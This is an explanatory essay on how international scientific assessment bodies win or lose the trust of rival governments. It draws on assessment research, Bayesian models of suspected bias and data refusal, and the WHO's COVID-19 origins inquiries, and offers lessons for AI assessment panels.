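# How scientific assessment bodies gain and lose the trust of rival blocs, and what an AI panel can learn

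## What scientific assessment bodies do and how trust in them is judged

A scientific assessment body is an organisation or group of experts that gathers evidence on a disputed question and reports its findings to several governments. The question may concern the climate, a country's nuclear programme, the origin of a virus or the use of a chemical weapon. The governments that receive the report often distrust one another, and many have capable scientists of their own. Some belong to rival blocs, which are groups of states that usually act together against another group, such as the United States and its allies against Russia and its partners. Since 2023 governments have also set up two such bodies for artificial intelligence (AI). The International AI Safety Report is a review of research that began after a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UN's Independent International Scientific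 Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026.

### Why rivals want a shared account of the facts

Most governments see some advantage in pooling expertise and data rather than relying only on their own scientists, according to *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006), the opening chapter of a book that compares assessments of climate change, acid rain, biodiversity and water. Evidence about a problem that crosses borders is spread across many countries, and no single government can collect all of it. Pooling also helps governments bargain. Two governments that want to limit something they both do, such as testing warheads or burning coal, have to agree on how much of it is going on and what would count as a breach. If each side brings only its own figures, the talks can stall in disputes over the figures.

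Many scholars of international relations have long doubted that joint assessments can work. They hold that officials expect other governments to produce and spread information for their own advantage, and so see a joint assessment as another way for strong countries to steer weak ones. Officials are most suspicious when a finding affects security or the economy. But Clark and colleagues also write that officials become more receptive when the matter is complex and uncertain, and when they can see that their own country's welfare depends on what other governments do. A virus or an arms race meets both conditions, and it affects security and the economy as well. Rival governments therefore have good reason both to want a common account of the facts and to doubt any particular one.

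### Four kinds of body

Some assessment bodies review published research. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Keating (2026) explains in *Q&A* that its rules require reports to be relevant to policy and neutral about which policy to choose. Most of the research these bodies review is open to anyone, so a government cannot easily withhold evidence from them. But they can do little with a question that no public research has addressed.

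An inspection body has a treaty right to visit sites and check what a state declares. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors, for instance, check states' accounts of their nuclear material. Inspectors can obtain evidence that is not published in any journal. Their findings also concern a named state, which may face serious consequences as a result.

Other expert groups form to investigate a single event. One example is the group that the World Health Organization (WHO) convened on the origins of COVID-19. These groups often have no right to enter the country where the event took place, and work with whatever that country agrees to hand over.

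Scientists also meet unofficially, as at the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought together researchers from both sides of the Cold War. The participants speak for themselves, and no government has to accept their conclusions. Such meetings therefore cannot produce binding findings, but they are useful for trying out an idea that neither side could yet put forward officially, because either government can disown it later.

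### From mandate to use

Most assessments follow similar steps, though an unofficial meeting may skip one or two. Somebody sets the mandate, and somebody chooses the members. The members get access to evidence, draft a text and have it approved. The body then releases the report, and governments decide whether to use it. A government can lose confidence in the assessment at any step. The clearest examples come from environmental science, where researchers have studied the failures at some length.

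A mandate can set the wrong questions. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), a working paper on how science reaches decision makers, cites the Global Biodiversity Assessment. The assessment's main intended readers were the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, who had little interest in the questions the assessors had chosen and largely ignored the answers. The choice of members caused trouble in the early years of the IPCC, when participants from developing countries began to ask why so few scientists and viewpoints from their part of the world were included.

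The same paper also describes how evidence was left out of assessments of the cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. Fisheries scientists estimate the size of a stock and use that estimate to calculate how many fish the boats can safely catch. Before the northern cod collapsed, the scientists used catch rates from the offshore fleet, which maintained that the stock was healthy. Inshore fishermen were catching fewer and fewer fish but had no way to get that evidence into the calculations. They attacked the science, and even more the unfairness of using one fleet's evidence and leaving out the other's. Between governments, such a gap can also be deliberate, when a state withholds its data.

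Drafters have to decide how much doubt to admit. People who dislike what an assessment implies will seize on any uncertainty or disagreement they find in it, but it will look dishonest to specialists if it includes none. Many bodies try to manage this with confidence language, fixed words such as "likely" that correspond to stated levels of probability. Readers may still not know what to do with a probability. Forecasters struggled with this when they tried to warn farmers in southern Africa of drought.

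Some assessment bodies let their scientists approve their own report, while others require government delegates to agree to the wording, so the final text is not the scientists' alone. The committee that advised Canada's fisheries department on Atlantic fish stocks worked so closely with the department that inshore fishermen regarded the two as equally political. The department later opened the process to more participants and made it more transparent. Cash and colleagues report that this seemed to help, although they had only preliminary interviews as evidence.

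A sound report can also come out at the wrong time. Governments in the IPCC have argued since 2024 over whether its next main reports should appear by 2028, when countries take stock of progress under the Paris climate agreement, or later, which would give developing countries longer to review them. Finally, countries differ considerably in how much they use assessments. Frank Biermann, in a study introduced by Clark and colleagues, asked why India took much less notice than richer countries did of the global reports on climate and biodiversity.

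### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

The usual terms for sorting these failures come from the same group of researchers. The main finding of *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash et al., 2003) is that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they raise the salience, credibility and legitimacy of the information together. Salience here means relevance. An assessment is relevant if it answers a question the decision maker faces, in time to affect the decision. It is credible if the user thinks the science is sound. It is legitimate if the user thinks the body made it fairly, without bias and with proper regard for the interests and views of the people it affects.

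All three are judgments, and people can judge the same document differently. In the 2002 paper's hypothetical example, state officials find a state survey of an underground water reserve credible because the state's best geologists did the work and their peers reviewed it. Local landowners distrust the survey because the geologists do not know conditions on their land. Most users cannot check the science directly, so they judge it by who took part, how the work was done, and whether the organisation has been right before. The same membership list can therefore lead one government to trust a body and a rival government to distrust it.

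The evidence for the 2003 finding comes from comparing case studies, more than 30 of them according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later article on how scientists communicate in a crisis. The working paper describes four areas of original research: groundwater in the US Great Plains, forecasts of El Niño (the periodic warming of the Pacific that brings drought to some regions and floods to others), maize and wheat breeding for poor farmers, and North Atlantic fisheries.

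The groundwater work is the most encouraging example of how the tests can be met. In southwest Nebraska, a local water district and an agricultural adviser organised a joint computer model of the aquifer. Farmers and state managers posed the questions, such as what would happen if pumping were capped or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal scientists did the modelling and submitted it to peer review, and the district's technicians measured the wells. Everyone could see how their contribution was used. Several districts in Texas also wanted to regulate pumping but had no such ties to the scientists, and by the late 1990s they lacked the figures they needed to persuade their residents.

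The researchers concluded from cases like these that each test has a threshold, and that a high score on two tests does not make up for falling below the threshold on the third. Excellent science may therefore go unused if the process behind it looks rigged.

A measure that raises one score can lower another. If officials help to frame the questions, the answers will be more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science. If the scientists shut the officials out, they protect their credibility but risk answering questions that don't matter to officials. Similarly, the crop breeders kept farmers away from the trials so that they could standardise their experiments. The science held up, but the resulting varieties lacked the taste and storage qualities that farmers wanted. Wider membership can make a body seem fairer to those it brings in and less serious to those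 who think the newcomers are there for political reasons. But scientists from a neglected region may also bring data that the others lacked, which raises all three scores. Cash and colleagues admit that they have found no formula for the balance. Their most useful suggestion for a divided audience is probably that whoever runs the process should answer to both sides, as the managers in Nebraska answered to both a locally elected board and the state.

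Other researchers have applied the framework to global health. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* judges the design of the WHO's committees by quality, relevance and legitimacy. It is less clear how far the framework applies to hostile governments, because the original cases mostly concern people who wanted the information and disagreed about its quality. The Great Plains farmers, for example, had no reason to hide their wells from a military enemy. Clark and colleagues also say that their case studies explore propositions rather than test them, and that passing all three thresholds appears necessary but not sufficient for influence.

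### Observable signs of trust between blocs

Cross-bloc trust is the willingness of governments in rival blocs to take part in a body, give it data and accept findings that hurt them. Nobody can observe this willingness directly, but it can be inferred from whether delegates and scientists attend, whether governments pay their dues, and whether ministries hand over data, including embarrassing data, or only send a summary. Governments' votes on budgets, leaders and resolutions are also evidence, as are their responses to unwelcome findings. A government may act on such a finding, dispute it with evidence of its own, or denounce the people who wrote it.

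Some of these signs are stronger evidence of trust than others. Attendance takes little effort, and a delegate can attend in order to slow things down. Dues are a small sum for a large state. Sharing data is a stronger sign, since the data may reveal what a government would like to hide. The strongest sign is a member's acceptance of a finding it dislikes. This can only appear after the body has reported such a finding, so years of well-attended meetings before then prove little.

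Signs of trust can also diverge. In early December 2026, governments agreed to fund the IPCC for another year but again put off deciding when its next reports should appear, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Two signs had already changed together in the United States, where President Trump signed a memorandum on 7 January 2026 directing federal agencies to end both participation in the IPCC and support for it (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026).

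Public trust is different from government trust and needs different evidence, such as opinion surveys. A government can leave a body that most of its citizens believe, or cooperate with one that many of them have never heard of. Public opinion matters to cross-bloc trust when it influences what a government does. But officials release the data, admit the inspectors and cast the votes, and they may have classified information or scientific advice that the public never sees.

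### Conduct and motive

A government may turn against an assessment body because of the body's conduct, such as whom it appointed, what it disclosed, how it worded its conclusions and whether it corrected its mistakes. It may also have its own motives, above all what it would lose by accepting the finding. To separate the two, we can ask whether the government would have rejected the finding however well the body had behaved.

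The American memorandum gives a single ground for every withdrawal, that membership is contrary to the interests of the United States, and it mentions no error in any IPCC report. The list covers 66 organisations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), and includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. It is hard to think of a rule for drafting IPCC reports that would have kept the panel off such a list. The Secretary of State's review behind the memorandum may contain more specific complaints, so the memorandum alone does not prove that the IPCC's conduct played no part.

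Research on assessments supports both kinds of explanation. Clark and colleagues note that decision makers ignore new information when they are already committed to their goals and methods, when they think the issue is not worth attention, or when they believe that others respond only to power. Better procedures would not change any of these conditions. In their book, Stacy VanDeveer attributed the growing influence of acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe largely to changes in the political setting, and much less to changes in the assessments. Liliana Andonova compared Polish and Bulgarian responses to assessments commissioned by the European Union and the World Bank and, by contrast, attributed the difference to how the assessors had worked, from collecting data to producing the final report.

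Judging whether a body's conduct caused a government's objection requires circumstantial evidence, because the dispute can't be replayed with a more careful body. It helps to know whether the government objected to the procedure before it knew the result, whether it has accepted the same procedure when the result suited it, whether governments with nothing at stake make the same complaint, and whether the objection survived after the body fixed the fault. The answer will often be mixed, because a careless body gives a hostile government a respectable reason to do what it already wanted to do, and that reason may then persuade governments that had no quarrel with the finding.

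A government may also disbelieve a report because it already had a low opinion of the people who wrote it, even if it has no stake in the result and no complaint about the procedure.

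## Why one report can persuade one government and not another

Such disbelief can be reasonable. How far a report should change a reader's mind depends on what the reader believed beforehand and how likely its writers were to write the same thing if the truth had been different. Bayes' rule, the probability formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, combines the two. A few invented numbers can show how two governments may read the same honest report, reason correctly and still disagree.

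### A model with a suspicious reader

Suppose an assessment body investigates whether some harm has occurred, such as a leak from a laboratory. It reports harm in 90% of cases where the harm is real and, by mistake, in 10% of cases where it is not. Before reading the report, a government thinks there is a 30% chance that the harm is real. In 1,000 cases like this one, the harm would be real in 300, and the body would report it in 270 of them. It would also raise 70 false alarms in the other 700 cases. Of the 340 reports of harm, 270 would be correct, so a government that receives such a report should now put the probability of harm at about 79%.

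The same calculation is quicker in odds. A 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7. A report of harm is nine times as likely when the harm is real as when it is not, so the rule multiplies the odds by nine, which gives 27 to 7, or 79% again. Statisticians call this multiplier the likelihood ratio. A ratio of one would leave the government's belief unchanged.

A second government also starts at 30%, but it doubts the body's honesty. Let q stand for its suspected bias, the probability it gives to the body reporting harm whatever the truth is. In this government's eyes, the chance of a harm report is 0.9(1 − q) + q if the harm is real and 0.1(1 − q) + q if it is not. A report of harm then multiplies the odds by:

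(0.9(1 − q) + q) / (0.1(1 − q) + q)

If q is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, and the second government's belief rises only to about 43%. The first government now thinks the harm is very likely, while the second still thinks it more likely that no harm occurred.

A finding of "no harm", by contrast, has the same effect on both governments. A body that reports harm whatever the truth is would never issue one, so the second government can conclude that the body was working honestly this time. The probability of the finding is 0.1(1 − q) if the harm is real and 0.9(1 − q) if it is not. The factor (1 − q) cancels, so the finding divides the odds of harm by nine for any q below 1, and both governments end up putting the probability of harm at about 4.5%.

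| Suspected bias (q) | Multiplier after a "harm" report | Belief after "harm" | Belief after "no harm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 79% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 67% | 4.5% |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 55% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 43% | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 32% | 4.5% |

Better science does little to close the gap between the two governments. Even if the body never made an honest mistake, the multiplier would only be 1/q. With q at 0.5, that would raise the second government's belief from 43% to 46%. Halving q, that government's suspicion of the body, would raise its belief to 55% with the science unchanged.

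The report also raises the second government's suspicion that the body is biased from 50% to about 75%, because the government thought an honest body had a 34% chance of reporting harm and a biased one was certain to. If the same body reports harm again, the government's belief in the harm rises by less than one percentage point. A report of harm from a separate body, under equal but unrelated suspicion, would raise that belief to 56%.

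Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, analyse a similar situation from the side of whoever commissions the report. In their example, a national leader wants a firm to invest and asks the central bank to assess the economy. The firm puts the chance that the economy is good at 50%, and it will invest heavily only if that chance reaches 75%. It believes that the bank can resist the leader's pressure two times in three. If the bank's official method is perfectly accurate, a favourable report raises the firm's estimate to exactly 75%. If the bank were slightly less able to resist pressure, no favourable report could secure the large investment.

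Governments may face similar thresholds. A government that starts with a 30% estimate of the chance of harm, and acts only when it thinks harm more likely than not, will act if q is just below a third but not otherwise. A small loss of trust can therefore end a report's influence. In the bank example, though, doubt can leave the firm better informed. When everyone trusts the bank completely, the leader does best with a vague report. When the firm has doubts, the leader has to let the bank publish bad news, because otherwise its good news would not convince the firm.

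### Advisers who lean one way

Political scientists reached the point about unexpected findings by studying advice. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, modelled a rational decision maker with only imperfect advisers and found that it can be sensible for such a person to seek out sources that favour what they already prefer. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, explains the benefit for foreign policy. When an adviser who normally favours a plan recommends against it, the objection alerts the leader to a danger more clearly than a neutral adviser's would.

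In the model above, a "no harm" finding from the suspected body is exactly as strong as one from a trusted body. It can be stronger if the body's bias makes it demand more proof before clearing a state. If investigators are so wary of a state that they clear it in only half the cases where it is innocent, and in one case in a hundred where it is guilty, their clearance divides the odds of guilt by 50 and lowers belief in its guilt from 30% to below 1%. For the same reason, a company's report that its own AI system failed a safety test carries weight.

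A government can also turn to its own scientists, who may know less. If it fully trusts national experts who are right 70% of the time, their report of harm multiplies its odds of harm by 2.3. A report from an international body that is right 90% of the time moves the odds no further once q reaches a third. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) study a leader's choice between a loyal adviser and a better informed but more biased one. They find that the leader eventually drops the better informed adviser as that adviser's bias grows.

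Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argued that strict neutrality is not enough to make a mediator persuasive. In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević that he had to accept NATO's terms over Kosovo. Kydd attributes the difference to the mediators' sympathies. Russia was close to Serbia and had no reason to exaggerate the threat, whereas Haig sympathised with the British.

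A mediator with no preference about the islands would have had the same difficulty. A mediator who only wants to prevent a war has a motive to tell each side that the other will fight, because a side that fears war asks for less. In Kydd's formal model, the listener believes only a mediator who leans somewhat, but not too far, towards the listener's side. The two cases support this only weakly, because NATO had also been bombing Serbia for weeks, and the threat of invasion may have been convincing whoever delivered it.

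Experts on an assessment body whose main wish is to prevent a pandemic or a war have a motive to overstate the danger, even if they favour neither bloc. Balancing the membership between blocs does not remove the suspicion that they are exaggerating. An alarming report will probably be more persuasive to a government if scientists who share that government's interests have signed it.

Kydd's result, however, covers only advice about how hard an opponent will fight. A later paper by Kydd, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, concludes that a mediator biased towards either side will fail to build trust between them, though the wish to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias. The risk of exposure can also make a mediator credible. According to *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, mediators from democracies have more to lose by deceiving the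 parties because a free press is more likely to catch them. An assessment body has a further advantage over any mediator because it can publish its data and let others check the result.

### When the same evidence drives readers apart

In the model, suspicion can weaken the effect of a report of harm but never reverse it, because the multiplier cannot fall below one. Yet governments' views sometimes shift in opposite directions after they read the same material. Psychologists call this belief polarisation and have often treated it as simply an error of reasoning.

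Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that two people can rationally draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In their example, two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is ahead. One believes Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player. The other believes Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is stronger. They also proved that if readers agree on how the evidence bears on the question, it must move their beliefs in the same direction, however different their starting points. Readers can diverge only if some other factor, such as who is playing white, also affects the evidence and they disagree about it.

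Suspected bias is one such factor. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study showing that it deterred crime and another showing that it did not. Each group became more confident of its original view. Jern and colleagues model this result with two readers who each think that most experts disagree with them and that researchers tend to find what they expect. In their example, the mixed evidence raises the supporter's confidence that the death penalty deters crime from 80% to about 88% and lowers the opponent's from 20% to about 12%. Jern and colleagues do not claim that the real participants reasoned this way, only that the experiment cannot rule it out.

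Rival blocs can start from the same view and still disagree after reading the same reports. Suppose two governments both put the probability of harm at 30%, and one body reports harm while another reports none. The first government trusts the first body fully but sees a 50% chance that the second would clear the accused state whatever the evidence. The second government trusts the second body fully but sees a 50% chance that the first would report harm whatever the evidence. After reading both reports, the first government puts the probability at 69% and the second at 8%. More reports from each side will not bring them to agreement while these suspicions remain.

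This does not excuse every polarised government. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that under standard Bayesian reasoning, your opinion today must match your best estimate of your rational opinion tomorrow, so you cannot reasonably predict which way the evidence will push you on balance. The suspicious government in the model meets this requirement because it thinks a harm report is twice as likely as a clearance, but a clearance would move it twice as far. A government that expects to be more hostile to a finding after any possible inquiry violates the requirement.

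### What a refusal to share data implies

A state under investigation often controls the evidence, and other governments must decide what to infer from a refusal to share it. The classic analysis, *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981), is about a seller who holds test data on a product and can conceal any of it but cannot falsify it. A seller with excellent results will show them. Buyers then know that a silent seller's results are less than excellent, so a seller with good results gains by showing them too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower grade. Buyers end up treating silence as very bad news, and sellers disclose everything that matters.

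Applied to states, the argument is that withholding data makes a government look guilty if honest data would clear it. How guilty it looks depends on how often innocent governments refuse. Suppose a guilty state refuses access 80% of the time. If an innocent one refuses only 5% of the time, a refusal multiplies the odds of guilt by 16 and raises belief in guilt from 30% to 87%. If innocent states refuse 60% of the time, a refusal raises that belief only to 36%.

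Milgrom assumed that disclosure costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back. If either assumption fails, silence is harder to interpret, as Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of teaching slides, explains for company managers. A manager may be silent because disclosure is expensive or because there is nothing to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* adds that people with bad news can exploit this. If product tests are sometimes inconclusive, a seller with a poor product stays quiet and passes for one whose tests were inconclusive. A health ministry that kept poor records early in an outbreak may likewise look the same to outsiders as one that is hiding its records.

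Military secrets are the most important exception between rival blocs. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections thorough enough to prove that a state is complying may also show an enemy how to attack it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have exposed its weaknesses. Their starkest example is Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him. The United States was trying to bring down the regime at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq was protecting the regime. The officials had some reason for their inference,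 because Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years and the same security office was responsible for hiding weapons work. But they assumed that a disarmed Iraq would have cooperated with inspectors.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies the same trade-off to verifying AI agreements. An assessment body can sometimes find out which explanation is true by offering access that protects the secret, for example through inspectors from a country the state trusts. A state that still refuses no longer has its best innocent explanation. What a refusal suggests also depends on convention. In Kydd's model, even a weak state accepts a mediator who may expose it if everyone reads refusal as a sign of something to hide, but not if everyone reads refusal as a sign of strength. A single refusal is therefore more telling when all states routinely grant access than when a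 body requests it only from suspects.

### Governments that already know the answer

The model describes governments that are unsure of the facts. A government that ran a secret weapons programme knows it did, so no report will change its belief. It may reject a true finding because admitting it would bring sanctions or disgrace, and its allies may do the same out of loyalty. Such a government will call the body biased, just as a sincere doubter would.

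Sincere doubt is hard to tell from bad faith, because a sincere government may also welcome a body's favourable findings and largely dismiss its unfavourable ones. The suspicious government in the model has good reason to do this, since it gives a clearance full weight and discounts a report of harm. But a sincere doubter's confidence should still shift a little with each unfavourable report from a separate source, and it should be able to name investigators whose findings it would accept and then give them the data. A government that knows it is guilty has reason to avoid both.

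The accused state may also be aiming its public accusations at third governments that do not know the truth, because their beliefs can still change. If it can raise the bias they suspect from zero to 0.5, their belief in a harm report falls from 79% to 43%, which may be too low for them to support sanctions. It can try this without disputing any of the evidence, by questioning who appointed the experts or who paid for their work.

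## When the country under study holds the data: the WHO and the origins of COVID-19

Such accusations have been common in the dispute over the origins of COVID-19. The first known patients fell ill in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. China's government controlled their medical records, the market where about a third of them had been, and the laboratories that some foreign officials suspected the virus had escaped from. The WHO, the UN's health agency, depended on that government for most of its evidence.

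### What the WHO may ask of a government

The main rules are the WHO's *International Health Regulations* (2005), which bind almost every country. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event on its territory may be an international emergency. It must then keep supplying accurate information, including laboratory results and the source of the risk where possible. If the WHO hears of an outbreak from someone else, it must ask the government concerned to verify the report before acting on it, and the government has 24 hours to reply.

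The WHO cannot enforce these duties. It must offer to help assess the outbreak, which may include sending experts, but the government can decline. If it does, and the danger is great enough, the WHO may tell other governments what it knows, taking the first government's views into account. WHO experts can enter a country only with permission, and governments have often made the WHO negotiate at length first, according to the Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), a review requested by the WHO's member states.

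### How Washington and Beijing read the first weeks

On 31 December 2019 the WHO learnt of the outbreak from an email in which Taiwan's disease control agency asked about news reports, a translated article on a disease-monitoring website, and a public bulletin from Wuhan's health commission, which the WHO's office in China noticed. None of these was a formal notification from Beijing. On 3 January the WHO formally asked China for verification, and Chinese officials gave it initial information on 44 cases the same day. The Independent Panel records that Chinese scientists made the virus's genome public on 11 January. Chinese experts did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus was passing between people.

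The WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in late January and then said that China was setting "a new standard for outbreak response". The Associated Press later obtained recordings of internal meetings in early January at which WHO officials complained that China was giving them too little data to assess the risk. It reported that they had praised China in public partly to persuade it to share more.

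Washington saw the WHO's praise of China as deference. President Trump suspended American funding in April 2020, and in a letter to Tedros in May he accused the WHO of lacking independence from China. But Trump had himself publicly thanked Xi in January for China's "efforts and transparency", so the WHO's tone cannot have been the only grievance. Beijing cited the WHO's praise as proof of its openness and accused Washington of shifting the blame for American failures.

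The emergency declaration caused a similar quarrel. The WHO's highest alarm is a "public health emergency of international concern", which the Director-General declares on the advice of outside experts. The affected state may put its case to them. The experts were divided when they met on 22 and 23 January. Tedros declared the emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. Trump's letter blamed the delay on pressure from Xi.

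The Independent Panel thought that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency declaration by 22 January and that the WHO could have told governments to assume human-to-human transmission. It placed much of the blame on the International Health Regulations, which favour waiting for evidence over taking precautions. The WHO also had reason to be wary, because critics had accused it of raising the alarm too readily over influenza in 2009. It is hard to say how much the eight-day delay mattered, because most governments did little even after the declaration. The panel called February 2020 a "lost month".

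Taiwan is not a member of the WHO because Beijing claims the island as part of China, and since 2017 Beijing has kept it out of the annual assembly even as an observer. Taiwan's government later said that its email of 31 December had hinted at human transmission by mentioning that patients were in isolation. The WHO replied that the email had only asked for information. In his letter, Trump took Taiwan's side and said the WHO had suppressed the warning, probably for political reasons. Beijing would not have accepted any sign that the WHO treated Taiwan as a separate state, and the Independent Panel wrote "Taiwan, China". Better science at the WHO could not have satisfied both Washington and Beijing on this point.

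Tedros had appointed the panel, according to its own release, *Expert independent panel calls for urgent reform of pandemic prevention and response*, so he had in effect chosen his own reviewers. Experts quoted in Devex's *WHO 'needs more powers' says independent panel co-chair Helen Clark* noted that the panel held no government, organisation or individual accountable. It was bolder in its proposals, which would let the WHO publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and investigate in any country at short notice, with standing visas for its experts. It also wanted the Director-General to serve a single seven-year term, with no re-election.

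Governments have not granted that access. They amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect for most states in September 2025 and for the rest a year later (WHO, 2024). In May 2025 they also adopted a pandemic agreement, promising to share information on new pathogens faster but keeping control of their own public health decisions (Global Issues, *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity*, 2025).

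### The joint study of 2021

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO member states sit, asked the Director-General to work with governments to "identify the zoonotic source of the virus", meaning the animal it came from. This mandate was narrow and did not obviously cover a laboratory accident. The WHO and China then agreed detailed terms of reference, dated 31 July (WHO 2020). Chinese researchers would carry out the first studies, and a joint team would review those studies and help to design a second phase.

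American officials objected to these terms before the team went to Wuhan. They complained that the WHO had not negotiated the terms openly and had departed from the assembly's mandate (Nebehay, 2020, *U.S. denounces terms for WHO-led inquiry into coronavirus origins*). The timing suggests they were not simply reacting to an unwelcome result, although the Trump administration was already calling the WHO "China-centric".

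The joint team had 17 Chinese members and 17 from other countries and international organisations. Peter Ben Embarek of the WHO and Liang Wannian of China led it together. According to the team's report (WHO, 2021), the WHO sent China its list of ten outside experts and heard two weeks later that Beijing had no objection. All members had equal standing and formed their conclusions jointly, so the Chinese members probably had a veto over the text. One of the ten, Peter Daszak, ran EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under most suspicion. The WHO judged that no member's declared interests interfered with the work, but critics of the study often cited his appointment.

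The international members spent 28 days in Wuhan. For the first 14, they were in quarantine and could meet their Chinese colleagues only by video. After that, health rules required them to arrange every visit in advance. They visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology once, on 3 February.

The WHO team saw a great deal of material that Chinese researchers had already processed. The researchers had reviewed 76,253 records of respiratory illness from October and November 2019 and picked out 92 possible early cases, none of which turned out to be COVID-19. They had tested more than 80,000 samples from animals across China without finding the virus, but had found it in 73 of 923 environmental samples from the market. The WHO joint report states that it gives methods and results "as presented by" the Chinese researchers. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said after the trip that they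 had asked for the individual data on the 174 earliest known patients and received only a summary.

The team ranked the possible explanations on a five-point scale from "extremely unlikely" to "very likely". It attached no probabilities to these terms and called the scale "arbitrary" in its report. It ranked a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely", reasoning that no laboratory had any record of a closely related virus before December 2019, that the relevant laboratories in Wuhan were well managed, and that their staff had shown no sign of infection. Wuhan's disease control laboratory had moved to a site near the market on 2 December, but it reported no disruption. These reasons relied largely on the laboratories' own accounts.

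The team gave more credence to the theory, popular in Beijing, that frozen food had brought the virus to Wuhan. It found no conclusive evidence that food transmits the virus and described the chance of contamination from an animal source as "very low", yet it rated this route "possible", two steps above a laboratory incident. It also proposed detailed follow-up studies of frozen food, but for laboratories it proposed only routine reviews worldwide and attention to any new evidence. Experts complained that the ranking had no objective criteria, Health Policy Watch reported.

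Ben Embarek announced the verdict in Wuhan on 9 February, seven weeks before the report appeared, and said the laboratory theory needed no further study, according to Bloomberg (2021). Devex quoted him as saying it was "very unlikely that anything could escape from such a place". But that August he said in a Danish television documentary that his Chinese counterparts had at first wanted no mention of a laboratory, and had accepted a mention only if the report recommended no specific studies of the idea.

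A reader who suspected such a bargain had good reason to discount the verdict. The model in the previous section applies here too. Suppose a government initially puts the chance of a leak at 30% and thinks there was a 50% chance that the team would clear the laboratories whatever the truth. If an honest team is right 90% of the time, as the model assumes, the verdict should lower the government's estimate only to about 20%. If the government trusted the team fully, its estimate would fall to 4.5%.

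### Objections and the refused second phase

Tedros also doubted the verdict. On 30 March 2021, the day the report came out, he told governments that the assessment had not been extensive enough and that the team had struggled to get raw data. He offered to send specialists to investigate the laboratory theory further. Kramer (2021), in *Here's what the WHO report found on the origins of COVID-19*, quoted him as saying that "all hypotheses remain on the table".

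The same day, the United States and 13 other governments, including Britain, Japan, Australia, Denmark and Norway, complained in a joint statement that the study had started late and lacked complete, original data and samples. Most of the 14 were American allies, so the statement does not prove that neutral governments shared the complaint. But Tedros, the Director-General, whom Washington had been accusing of favouring China, made the same point about the data.

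In July 2021 Tedros proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a vice-minister at China's National Health Commission, rejected the plan within a week, calling it disrespectful of common sense and arrogant towards science. Chinese officials argued that the joint study had already dealt with the laboratory theory and that the search should move to other countries. *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021), published that September by the state news agency Xinhua, described China's part in the first phase as open and transparent.

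### The second group and its missing evidence

The WHO then set up a group of its own, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). Its 27 members served in a personal capacity. One came from China, but China had neither a co-leader nor an equal share of the seats. SAGO met 52 times over about three and a half years. It considered four explanations in its report, *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*, which the WHO published on 27 June 2025.

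| Explanation | Joint study, 2021 | SAGO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread from animals | Through an intermediate species: likely to very likely. Directly: possible to likely | Best supported by the available evidence, but not conclusive |
| Accident during research | Extremely unlikely | Impossible to assess, so neither proved nor ruled out |
| Imported frozen food | Possible | No evidence for it |
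| Deliberate manipulation in a laboratory, then an accident | Not considered | Not supported by the evidence |

The case for an animal origin is circumstantial but fairly strong. Many early patients with no known link to the market lived near it. Swabs from several stalls contained both the virus and genetic traces of animals that can catch it, such as raccoon dogs. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market or traced the animals to their farms. The closest known bat viruses share at most 96.8% of their genome with the pandemic virus, so they are too distant to be its direct source. SAGO also doubted some of the reassuring Chinese results. The criteria for reviewing the 76,253 medical records would have missed milder cases, and it seemed unlikely that no animal in mainland China had caught the virus from people when animals in so many other countries had.

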